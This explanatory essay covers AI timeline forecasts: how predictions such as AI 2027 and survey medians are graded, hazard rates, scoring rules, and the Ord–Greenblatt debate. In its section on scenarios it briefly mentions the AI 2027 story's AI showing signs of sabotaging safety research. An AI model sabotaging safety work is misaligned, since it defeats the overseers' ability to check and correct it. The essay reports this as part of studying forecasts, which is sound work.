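Even a forecast of a benchmark score can be graded differently depending on which reported score is used. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, calls the SWE-bench prediction remarkably close because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in September 2025. The review also gives Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 80%, while Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the same model 74.5%. The higher scores probably come from runs in which the model could make several attempts and submit the best one.

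The overall pace has risen since. An update to the February article puts it at about 75% as of July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) puts it at 70–90% in August. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The authors chose 2027 as the most likely year, but when they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Both therefore thought that events would probably run behind the scenario, so a pace below 100% does not show that they were overconfident.

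In November 2026, METR's report on Anthropic found that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the part of this acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Such a result was very unlikely under their August model, and it surprised others too. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, thezvi reports. But Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks before the METR report, so forecasters who were surprised had either missed that estimate or not believed it.

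METR's finding is a weak basis for scoring a forecast, because METR says much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted could be read in several ways. Naam reaches the opposite verdict from data published by OpenAI and Google, finding that the tasks AI completes in real research are much shorter than *AI 2027* implied.

Both verdicts can be right, since one concerns how fast benchmark scores rise at Anthropic and the other concerns how long a task AI at other companies can finish. If so, AI sped up progress sooner than *AI 2027* predicted but was doing less unsupervised work at that point than the scenario had predicted, a difference that a single percentage for the whole scenario doesn't show.

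### Predictions over decades

The target dates of most famous long-range predictions have not yet passed. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that a $10 million supercomputer would match the computing power of a human brain before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. He estimated that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, and by that measure both computers arrived early. Human-level intelligence did not arrive with them, so his hardware forecast, though good, was a poor guide to AI capability.

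In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which it has to convince a judge in conversation that it is human. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. People now often credit both with foresight because their dates are close to those of current forecasts. But this agreement doesn't show that they were right, since all these forecasts will have been wrong if human-level AI arrives in 2050.

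In 2020 Cotra used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and her median date for such an AI was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to 2040. Her first date now looks late partly because she assumed software would become roughly 30% more efficient each year, while the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected for the whole process of building a model start at a 3.5-fold efficiency gain per year.

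In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the year. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. The study is good evidence that such dates used to contain little information, but weaker evidence about recent forecasts based on measured trends, which barely existed then.

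Until a milestone arrives, readers can examine only how a long-range forecast of it changes. The AI Futures Project has published the history of its two main forecasters' median dates for AGI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| 2020–2021 | 2030, then 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

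Lifland's change in 2022 was a response to his misses on MATH and MMLU. Between 2021 and April 2025 he moved his median five times, always to an earlier date. Forecasters who fully account for the evidence should not be able to guess which way they will move next, so this run suggests that he was adjusting too little each time. But five moves in the same direction would also happen by chance about once in 16 cases, and his next two moves, in 2025, were to later dates.

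In 2026 the revisions changed direction again, this time toward earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project, by April Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. In August his 80% range for the arrival of the Automated Coder was January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070, although both used the same forecasting model.

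Since 2020, Metaculus has asked its users two questions about when general AI will arrive. The first is about a "weakly general" AI, which must pass a Turing test, do well in exams and learn an old Atari game. The second has harder conditions, including assembling a model car. In 2020 the median dates for both were decades away. In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, they were roughly 2025 for the first question and 2033 for the second. The median for the harder question had moved to 2031 by the end of 2024, but by 26 July 2026 it had moved back to October 2032.

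For the weaker question, the median on that day was August 2028. The median date was about two years away in 2023 and still about two years away in 2026, even though AI had improved enormously. One reason may be that somebody has to test a single system on all the question's conditions, and companies have little reason to teach their best models an old Atari game.

### How much weight the record can bear

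Forecasters have underestimated progress on many benchmarks, but a better language model raises scores in mathematics, programming and exams at once. Many of the misses result from a few events, such as Minerva in 2022 and the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, so the record may contain only three or four independent surprises. In nearly all of them, progress was faster than forecast, which is some evidence of a bias towards caution but not enough to calculate a correction for the next forecast. Adding a large correction to the AI Digest survey's forecasts for 2025 would have made them less accurate on three of the five benchmarks.

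Organisers of forecasting exercises pick benchmarks that AI has not yet mastered and that companies care about, and scores on these are the most likely to rise quickly. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks, unlike real research, come with clear feedback and rarely involve several jobs at once, so a forecaster who is right about RE-Bench scores may still be wrong about when AI will be able to automate research.

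Some forecasts never get a clear result. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk ratings during 2025, so nobody could score the survey's question about it. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the essay's eight major predictions on track and four still open or too early to grade. It judged the eighth, that open-source models would fade, clearly wrong. The reviewer wrote down in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes the grading easier to dispute.

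The wording of one LEAP question caused a different problem. Panellists had to predict how other people would later judge AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported their answers as if they described progress itself. The institute changed the text after titotal and others objected, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

Many forecasters, including Steinhardt, Todd, Cotra and the AI Futures Project, also grade their own forecasts. They have mostly been open about their misses, but they still decide which metrics count and how close is close enough. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions from 2018 to 2025, rating 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. Because these predictions had no probabilities, the 48% success rate could reflect poor judgement or a preference for bold claims.

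Publishing every prediction at least keeps people from remembering only the ones that came true. Kokotajlo became known partly for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date might take the scenario for a slightly garbled history of the following years. He deserves credit, but other people also wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and hardly anyone has gone back to grade those who were wrong. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who foresaw in 2025 how fast AI would advance in mathematics. Without a list of Schmidt's other predictions, nobody can tell whether that was skill or luck.

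## How to build and score a probability distribution over dates

Most scored AI forecasts covered only a few years. A milestone such as AGI may be decades away or may never arrive, so a forecaster has to spread probability over a wide range of dates. Graders then need a way to score the forecast before all of those dates have passed.

### Cumulative probability and the hazard rate

Forecasters usually write a distribution over dates as a cumulative probability F(t), the chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of year t. The chance of arrival in a particular year is the rise in F during that year. Dividing this by the probability still left at the start of the year gives the hazard rate:

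h(t) = [F(t) − F(t − 1)] ÷ [1 − F(t − 1)]

A forecaster can also start from hazard rates and build the curve. To find the chance that the milestone has still not arrived after several years, multiply the chances of getting through each year without it:

1 − F(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

For example, hazard rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive years leave a chance of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, that the event has not happened by the end of the third year. Adding the three rates would incorrectly give a 60% chance that it has.

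Converting a finished forecast into hazard rates can reveal hidden assumptions. In August 2026, Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. This implies a hazard rate of about 24% a year until 2030 and about 13% a year for the next five years. The drop makes sense if not having an Automated Coder by 2030 would mean that the problem is harder than the model assumes. A forecaster who doesn't believe that should change one of the two probabilities.

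### Mixing several models

If several models give different curves, a forecaster can assign each one a weight and average their probabilities at every date:

F(t) = w₁ · F₁(t) + w₂ · F₂(t) + …

The weights add up to 1. The variance of the mixture is the weighted average of the models' own variances, plus the variance of their mean dates around the overall mean. Suppose one model has a mean of 2029 and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and another has a mean of 2035 and a standard deviation of three years. With equal weights, the mixture has a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of 3.8 years, which is wider than either model. If both models had the same mean, the mixture's standard deviation would be only 2.4 years. A mixture is wider than all of its models only if their mean dates are far enough apart.

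Averaging the models' dates instead of their probabilities hides how much the models disagree. If both curves in the example have the same shape, averaging their dates gives a standard deviation of 2.25 years and makes 2032 the most likely year, although it is not the most likely year in either model.

The AI Futures Project's methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizon gave similar dates, so mixing them makes the distribution only slightly wider and can't account for a mistake that all three share.

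### Conditions and the chance of "never"

A cumulative curve can level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks a milestone may never arrive, or not this century. Some forecasters instead give a distribution that assumes arrival. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel separately for the chance of arrival before 2100 and for the likely dates if that happens. The median expert thought arrival before 2100 was 80% likely and, assuming it, gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

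To remove the condition, multiply each of these percentages by 0.8. The last column of the table converts the results into hazard rates.

| By | Assuming arrival before 2100 | Without that assumption | Average yearly hazard rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% |

Without the condition, the chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058 instead of 2050. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers and assumes that probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The shift depends heavily on the panel's 80% chance of arrival before 2100. If that chance were 67%, the unconditional median would be 2065, and if it were below 50%, there would be no median this century.

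The AI Futures Project's dates depend on a different condition, that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Multiplication alone can't turn them into unconditional dates, because readers also need to estimate the chance of a slowdown and how much delay it would cause.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays every arrival date by five years. Halstead's 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 then falls to 0.7 × 60%, or 42%, because a slowdown would rule out arrival by that date. His 80% chance by January 2035 falls only six percentage points, to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60%, or 74%. The median moves from before 2030 to after it. The slowdown's probability and length are invented here, but a reader who wants to know when an Automated Coder will actually exist has to choose values for both.

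If a slowdown happened, graders would also have no outcome to compare with the AI Futures Project's dates. The panel's condition is less of a problem because the panel members gave a probability for it.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The form of a question can shift a distribution even more than an unstated condition can. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI journals or conferences.

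AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation, which it called full automation of labour. Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone. Half received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the years, while the rest received fixed numbers of years and supplied the probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers, and the next table gives the medians.

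| What respondents had to estimate | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks typically answered 20. Those asked for the chance within 20 years typically answered 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues found the same difference, with the 50% date 17 years away when the question fixed the probability and 34 years away when it fixed the year. AI Impacts assigned the two forms of the question at random, so the gap can't be due to more cautious people receiving one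 of them. Tetlock and colleagues found that people raise their probabilities too little as the lead time grows, which may partly explain why fixing the year produces later dates.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a larger effect. In the combined answers, the chance that machines would outperform humans at every task reached 50% by 2047, but the chance that every occupation would be automatable reached 50% only by 2116. The second date should be no later than the first, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because respondents were told to assume no major disruption to science only in the question about tasks. Respondents also answered the question about all occupations only after considering truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then naming a job they thought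 would be among the last to become automatable.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the later date as also requiring economic deployment. But both definitions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", though some respondents may have considered adoption anyway.

AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they started working in it. Extending that pace gives a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far below the 93 years for occupations.

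#### From individual answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three answers. They then averaged the probabilities at each date, giving every respondent equal weight in the resulting mixture. Averaging the years instead would have been useless, since the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

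A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't always match a respondent's three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass through all three points, but this hardly changed the combined result.

Taking the median probability at each date instead of the mean mattered more, because it gives a narrower distribution. Adamczewski took the median and pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. His curve gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, while the original curve for tasks reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, so neither curve is clearly the right summary of what the researchers believe.

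Any single curve also hides how much respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. AI Impacts draws a much narrower confidence interval around its average, because that interval shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much individual answers vary. Readers may also see only one of the two milestones. Adamczewski found that, of seven articles citing the survey that reported either date, six gave only the date for tasks and none gave only the date for occupations.

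#### The round published in September 2026

In the fourth round, with answers from December 2024, the 50% dates moved to 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, which shrank the gap between them from 69 years to 56. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, about 10% of recipients responded, and the analysis includes 1,580 people. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws its sample from. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

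Who answers can matter as much as the wording. In a survey from around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked nearly the same question about all tasks, and the median answer was 2030. Epoch AI reports that 90% of the respondents expected the milestone by 2040. About three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. The two surveys took place within weeks of each other, but their medians are 12 years apart.

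Even a single panel's answers to different questions may be inconsistent. In spring 2026, when METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. But the median expert did not give a 50% chance of eight hours until 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 takes about two and a half years or more. Perhaps the experts expected a sharp slowdown. But one question fixed the date and the other fixed the time horizon, and this difference in framing may also have affected their answers, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys.

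### Why a median can recede without any error

Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in every year that begins without it. The chance that it has still not arrived after t years is 0.9^t, which falls to a half when

t = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years

If a year passes without the milestone, the median wait stays the same, so the median date moves one year later even though the forecaster has not changed their mind. At the start of 2027 the median is in the second half of 2033, and if the milestone has not happened by the start of 2030, the median is in the second half of 2036.

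This is consistent with the principle that good forecasters can't predict the direction of their next revision, because that principle applies to the probability of a fixed event. At the start, the chance of arrival within seven years is 52%. There is a 10% chance that the milestone arrives in the first year, which would raise that probability to 100%, and a 90% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 47%. The weighted average, 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 47%, is still 52%. Medians seem to drift only later because forecasters stop updating them once the milestone has arrived.

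The median date can also move later by more than a year for each year that passes without the milestone. A forecaster might give equal weight to two models, one with a yearly hazard rate of 30% and the other with 3%. The median is then a little over five years away. If five years pass without the milestone, the weight on the 30% model falls to 16%, because such a long wait was much less likely under that model. The median is now about 17 years away. By contrast, if the hazard rate rises over time, for example because investment in AI keeps growing, the median moves later by less than a year for each year that passes.

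These calculations help in judging Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI, whose median was about two years away in both March 2023 and July 2026. With a constant hazard rate of 29% a year, the median is always two years away, and the chance of no arrival in the 40 months between those dates is about 31%. The forecasters may have been too optimistic, but the shift in the median date is weak evidence of that.

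Many revisions have causes other than the passing of time. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030 in the nine months after April 2025, a delay of at least two years. Under a constant hazard rate, nine months without AGI would account for only nine months of that delay. Then, in 2026, he moved his dates earlier, which the passing of time alone can't explain. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) plots successive forecasts by the same individuals, partly because a change in a group's forecast may come entirely from a change in who is forecasting.

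### The logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule under which a forecaster's penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability they gave to what happened. The penalty is zero if they gave the outcome 100%, 0.69 if they gave it 50%, and infinite if they gave it no probability.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also depends on how far the forecast dates are from the real one:

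CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

H(t) is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 afterwards. At each date, the squared difference between F(t) and H(t) is the Brier score for the question "has it happened yet?", and the integral adds these scores up over time. If the forecast is a single date, F jumps from 0 to 1 on that date, so it differs from H only between the forecast date and the real one. A forecast of exactly 2028 for something that happens in 2031 therefore scores 3, the absolute error in years, whereas the same forecast would receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

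The next table compares two forecasters who divide the future into 2027, 2028–2029, and 2030 or later, which includes "never". The confident forecaster gives these periods 80%, 15% and 5%, and the broad one gives them 15%, 25% and 60%. The table uses the ranked score for periods instead of exact dates, so the score is the sum of the squared differences between F and H at the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. Lower is better for both scores.

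| Milestone arrives | Logarithmic, confident | Logarithmic, broad | Ranked, confident | Ranked, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.22 | 1.90 | 0.04 | 1.08 |
| 2028–2029 | 1.90 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 2030 or later | 3.00 | 0.51 | 1.54 | 0.18 |

For instance, if the milestone arrives in 2028, H is 0 at the end of 2027 and 1 at the end of 2029. The confident forecaster's cumulative probabilities are 80% and 95%, so the ranked score is 0.8² + 0.05², or about 0.64.

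The broad forecaster does better in two of the three cases, but breadth isn't an advantage in itself. Each forecaster, judging by their own probabilities, should expect the lower average logarithmic penalty. If the confident forecaster's probabilities are right, the average penalty is 0.6 for the confident forecast and 1.8 for the broad one. If the broad forecaster's are right, it is 2.3 for the confident forecast and 0.9 for the broad one.

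A forecaster who knows nothing and assigns each period a probability of one third gets a logarithmic penalty of 1.10 whichever period the milestone arrives in. If it arrives in 2030 or later, this forecast does worse than the broad one, even though it is more spread out. A forecast of 5%, 15% and 80% is as narrow as the confident one, but its penalty in the same case is only 0.22. The logarithmic score rewards probability placed on what actually happens, so spreading probability widely helps only when the forecaster can't tell which periods should get more of it.

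Near misses can affect the two scores differently. Suppose a third forecaster gives the periods 15%, 80% and 5%, and the milestone arrives in 2030 or later. The logarithmic penalty is 3.00, the same as for the confident forecaster, because both forecasters gave that outcome 5%. The ranked score is 0.93, compared with 1.54 for the confident forecaster, because the third forecaster put most of the probability on dates closer to the actual one.

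The CRPS is hard to use when a forecast gives some probability to "never". If a forecaster gives "never" a 20% chance and the milestone arrives, F stays at least 0.2 below H forever, and every later year adds at least 0.04 to the score. The total is infinite unless graders choose a final date in advance, such as 2100. The logarithmic score can treat "never" as one of the outcomes, though graders still need a date on which to stop waiting.

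### Scoring a forecast before the milestone arrives

Graders can also score each year that passes without the milestone. At the end of 2027, they can check the hazard rate that each forecaster gave for that year. If the milestone has not arrived, the confident forecaster, who gave that outcome a 20% chance, gets a logarithmic penalty of −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The broad forecaster, who gave it an 85% chance, gets a penalty of 0.16.

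For the next two years, graders use the probabilities that remain. The confident forecaster had put 20% on dates after 2027, including 5% on 2030 or later, so the remaining chance of no arrival in 2028–2029 is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. For the broad forecaster, it is 60 ÷ 85, or 71%. If the milestone has still not arrived by the end of 2029, the new penalties are 1.39 and 0.35. Adding the earlier penalties gives 3.00 and 0.51, as in the table. Scoring in stages therefore gives the same total as a single score at the end, and it lets forecasters revise their remaining probabilities each year.

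Before the milestone occurs, graders can also calculate the part of the CRPS that covers dates up to the present, because H is 0 at all of those dates.

Forecasters who predict late dates score better early on. Someone who says the milestone will never arrive has a perfect score until it arrives, then receives an infinite logarithmic penalty. Evidence also builds up slowly when hazard rates are low. If one forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't already, and another gives it 2%, ten years without it are only 2.3 times as probable under the 2% forecast as under the 10% forecast.

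Forecasters can be scored more often if they predict measurements that are due sooner. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project invited people to record predictions for the year, having found the same exercise useful for 2025. It combined the 2025 forecasts by taking the median of the individual forecasters' medians. Graders can measure the absolute error of that combined number for a benchmark score or a revenue figure, but they can't tell from it whether the forecasters' ranges were too narrow.

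## Dates or distributions: how forecasts should be stated

Forecasters who have a full distribution still have to decide how much of it to publish. The AI Futures Project put a single year in the title of *AI 2027*, and many readers took that year to be the forecast.

### What happened to *AI 2027*

When the group began writing the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. His median had slipped to 2028 by the time the scenario came out in April 2025, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and changing the year would have been annoying. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four fifths of the futures the team considered possible.

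By late January 2026, several newspapers had reported that the forecast had changed. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the revision of a "doom timeline". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his timeline back. TechCentral.ie gave the new dates as the early 2030s, instead of 2027, for AI that can code by itself, and 2034 for superintelligence.

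The AI Futures Project objected that the coverage mixed up different statistics. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode, 2027, with the new model's median-parameter run. That run used Lifland's parameters, which the model's website displayed by default, but the newspapers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. Some articles wrongly implied that the group had once been confident of 2027.

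The next table compares like with like. The recent mode comes from Lifland's interview with AXRP.

| Statistic | April 2025 | Around January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1–2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| Median-parameter run for a superhuman coder | January 2027 | December 2031 | almost 5 years |

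Someone who subtracts the 2027 in the first row from the early 2030s in the last gets a change of four or five years, and may attribute it to Kokotajlo, whose median had moved by about half as much. The newspapers were right that both forecasters now expected AGI later. The group's model had also changed by close to five years, but the headlines were not about the model.

The AI Futures Project accepts that the comparison was tricky, because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It has since added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and made Kokotajlo's parameters the default on the website. It also wrote to the publications' general contact addresses, and reports in a comment on the post that only one publication replied, denying any error.

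Lifland told AXRP that the title was one reason people focused on the date more than the group had expected. He thinks this did some good, because many readers learned that AGI could arrive soon. But others fixated on exactly 2027, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median.

### Ord's argument for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His milestone is AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose it because most plans need to produce results before then. One reader objected that nobody could tell when AI had reached this milestone. Ord replied that precise milestones can depend on details that hardly matter to anyone preparing for AI. For example, a forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote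 jobs may depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans.

Ord's argument starts from disagreement among well-informed people. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who considers only a narrow range of years possible has to believe that most of the experts whose forecasts fall outside it are wrong. Ord finds that hard to justify, because these experts come from different fields and no single person can judge all their evidence.

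Ord points out that individual forecasters are also very uncertain, even those known for short timelines. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 peaked in 2028, but he gave AGI only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median for his milestone is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away.

A single number leaves out most of the distribution. Kokotajlo's median was about four years away, and Ord thinks almost everyone would understand "four years" as three to five. He imagines a policymaker who hears the full distribution explained and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will come. Ord considers this an exaggeration, but closer to the truth than "four years".

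For planning, Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution into US presidential terms, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% in all later terms. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be unprepared in almost two thirds of cases. The uncertainty also doesn't allow officials to choose whichever date they like. If experts gave a volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year, a mayor could not ignore it just because it might stay quiet. Waiting for better evidence won't work either, since Ord expects the uncertainty to last until AI is about to arrive, when only crude measures will be left.

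Plans for the late arrival of transformative AI have to allow for changes in the world before then. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one more president, other companies may lead AI development, and China may have built a strong chip industry of its own. Work tailored to today's politicians and companies could be useless by then. Slower projects also become worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were not a concern.

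Amodei and Erdil were forecasting different milestones, so some of the gap between their dates would remain even if they agreed about everything that will happen. This weakens the argument from disagreement. The individual distributions don't have this problem, because each describes one person's uncertainty about one milestone.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt accepts that the distribution should be wide. He gives the full automation of AI research roughly a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. But he thinks most people should work on preparing for early arrival. He argues that their work would make more difference in that case, because few people are working on the problem now, early arrival is more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if automation comes late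 than work aimed at late arrival would be if it comes early.

A rough calculation shows how these reasons combine. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of arriving early, and work aimed at either early or late arrival is useless in the other case. Work aimed at early arrival is then the better choice only if it does more than three times as much good in its own case as work aimed at late arrival does in its own. Now suppose that work aimed at early arrival keeps half its value if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival keeps only a fifth of its value if AI comes early. Work aimed at early arrival then has to do only about 1.3 times as much good. These fractions are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example shows that two people with identical distributions can reasonably choose different work.

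Ord and Greenblatt also agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Ord wants governments, universities and charities to prepare more for AI arriving early, and he accepts that work done now is more valuable because it is neglected. He worries that people who already specialise in AI risk may be betting on an early date rather than just hedging against one, but he isn't sure, because nobody has a full list of what these specialists are working on. Another of his readers thinks that much of the specialists' research still assumes there will be plenty of time, since it rarely considers how anyone would use the results if AI came soon.

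Greenblatt is most sympathetic to an exception for work on making the long-run future better, as opposed to preventing a catastrophe, because that work may achieve more if AI comes late. He is very uncertain about this exception but doesn't currently believe it holds.

### What a date or a scenario can do

A probability distribution over dates does not describe the events leading up to them. *AI 2027* describes China stealing the leading company's model, the US government getting involved, and a committee voting on whether to slow down after signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. Someone responsible for a company's security can read it and ask whether they could prevent such a theft.

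Lifland told AXRP that the group wanted to give other people something definite to disagree with. By writing out the scenario, they also found a problem they would probably have missed if they had only estimated dates. They tried for some time to write a good ending in which making the AI safe took longer than a two- or three-month pause, but they could not find political assumptions that made it realistic.

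A concrete story also reaches more people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that the group partly wanted to wake up the world, because many employees of the leading AI companies already expected something similar. Lifland says the attention the group's scenario received was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, but he was disappointed that it led to few good alternative scenarios.

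Dated details are also easier to check than a distribution. When Second Thoughts disputed the group's estimate that progress had been 65% as fast as in the scenario, both sides could argue over the same published predictions. If the group had published only a distribution for AGI, they would have had almost nothing to check by then.

But a detailed scenario tends to leave out surprises. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always writes down the most likely outcome will never include it, even though it has a 60% chance of happening at least once over 30 months. Many such surprises, including wars, strict regulation and financial crises, would delay AI. A scenario without them therefore tends to reach its ending too early, for the same reason that projects usually take longer than their step-by-step plans.

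Vivid details may also lead readers to remember a story as more probable than its authors thought it was. The authors had to choose particular goals for the AI in their story, and Lifland recalls giving those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

A year in the title creates a further risk. According to Ord, most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, and he expects some of them to dismiss the whole field if 2027 passes quietly. One of his readers thought 2029 or 2030 would have been more prudent. Lifland defends using the mode, provided it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. They were open about it in April 2025, but many people who see a title never read the explanation.

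### Objections to distributions

Critics say that numerical probabilities make guesses look like measurements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Elon Musk has put it at around 20% and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, puts the chance at 10–20%, but says that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess".

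These estimates concern disaster rather than dates, and they differ partly because people mean different things by disaster, from human extinction to a loss of control over society. But Hinton's criticism also applies to much of a distribution over dates, because forecasters choose many of its inputs by judgement, and running the model thousands of times does not change that.

Leaving the probabilities out of a forecast makes the forecaster's uncertainty harder to see without making the guess any better. Castro and colleagues concluded that forecasters can at best give probabilities for an epidemic that is still growing. Rounding the probabilities would remove some of the false precision. Nobody can justify the difference between 27% and 28% for AGI by a particular year, and "about one in four" would be just as useful to a planner.

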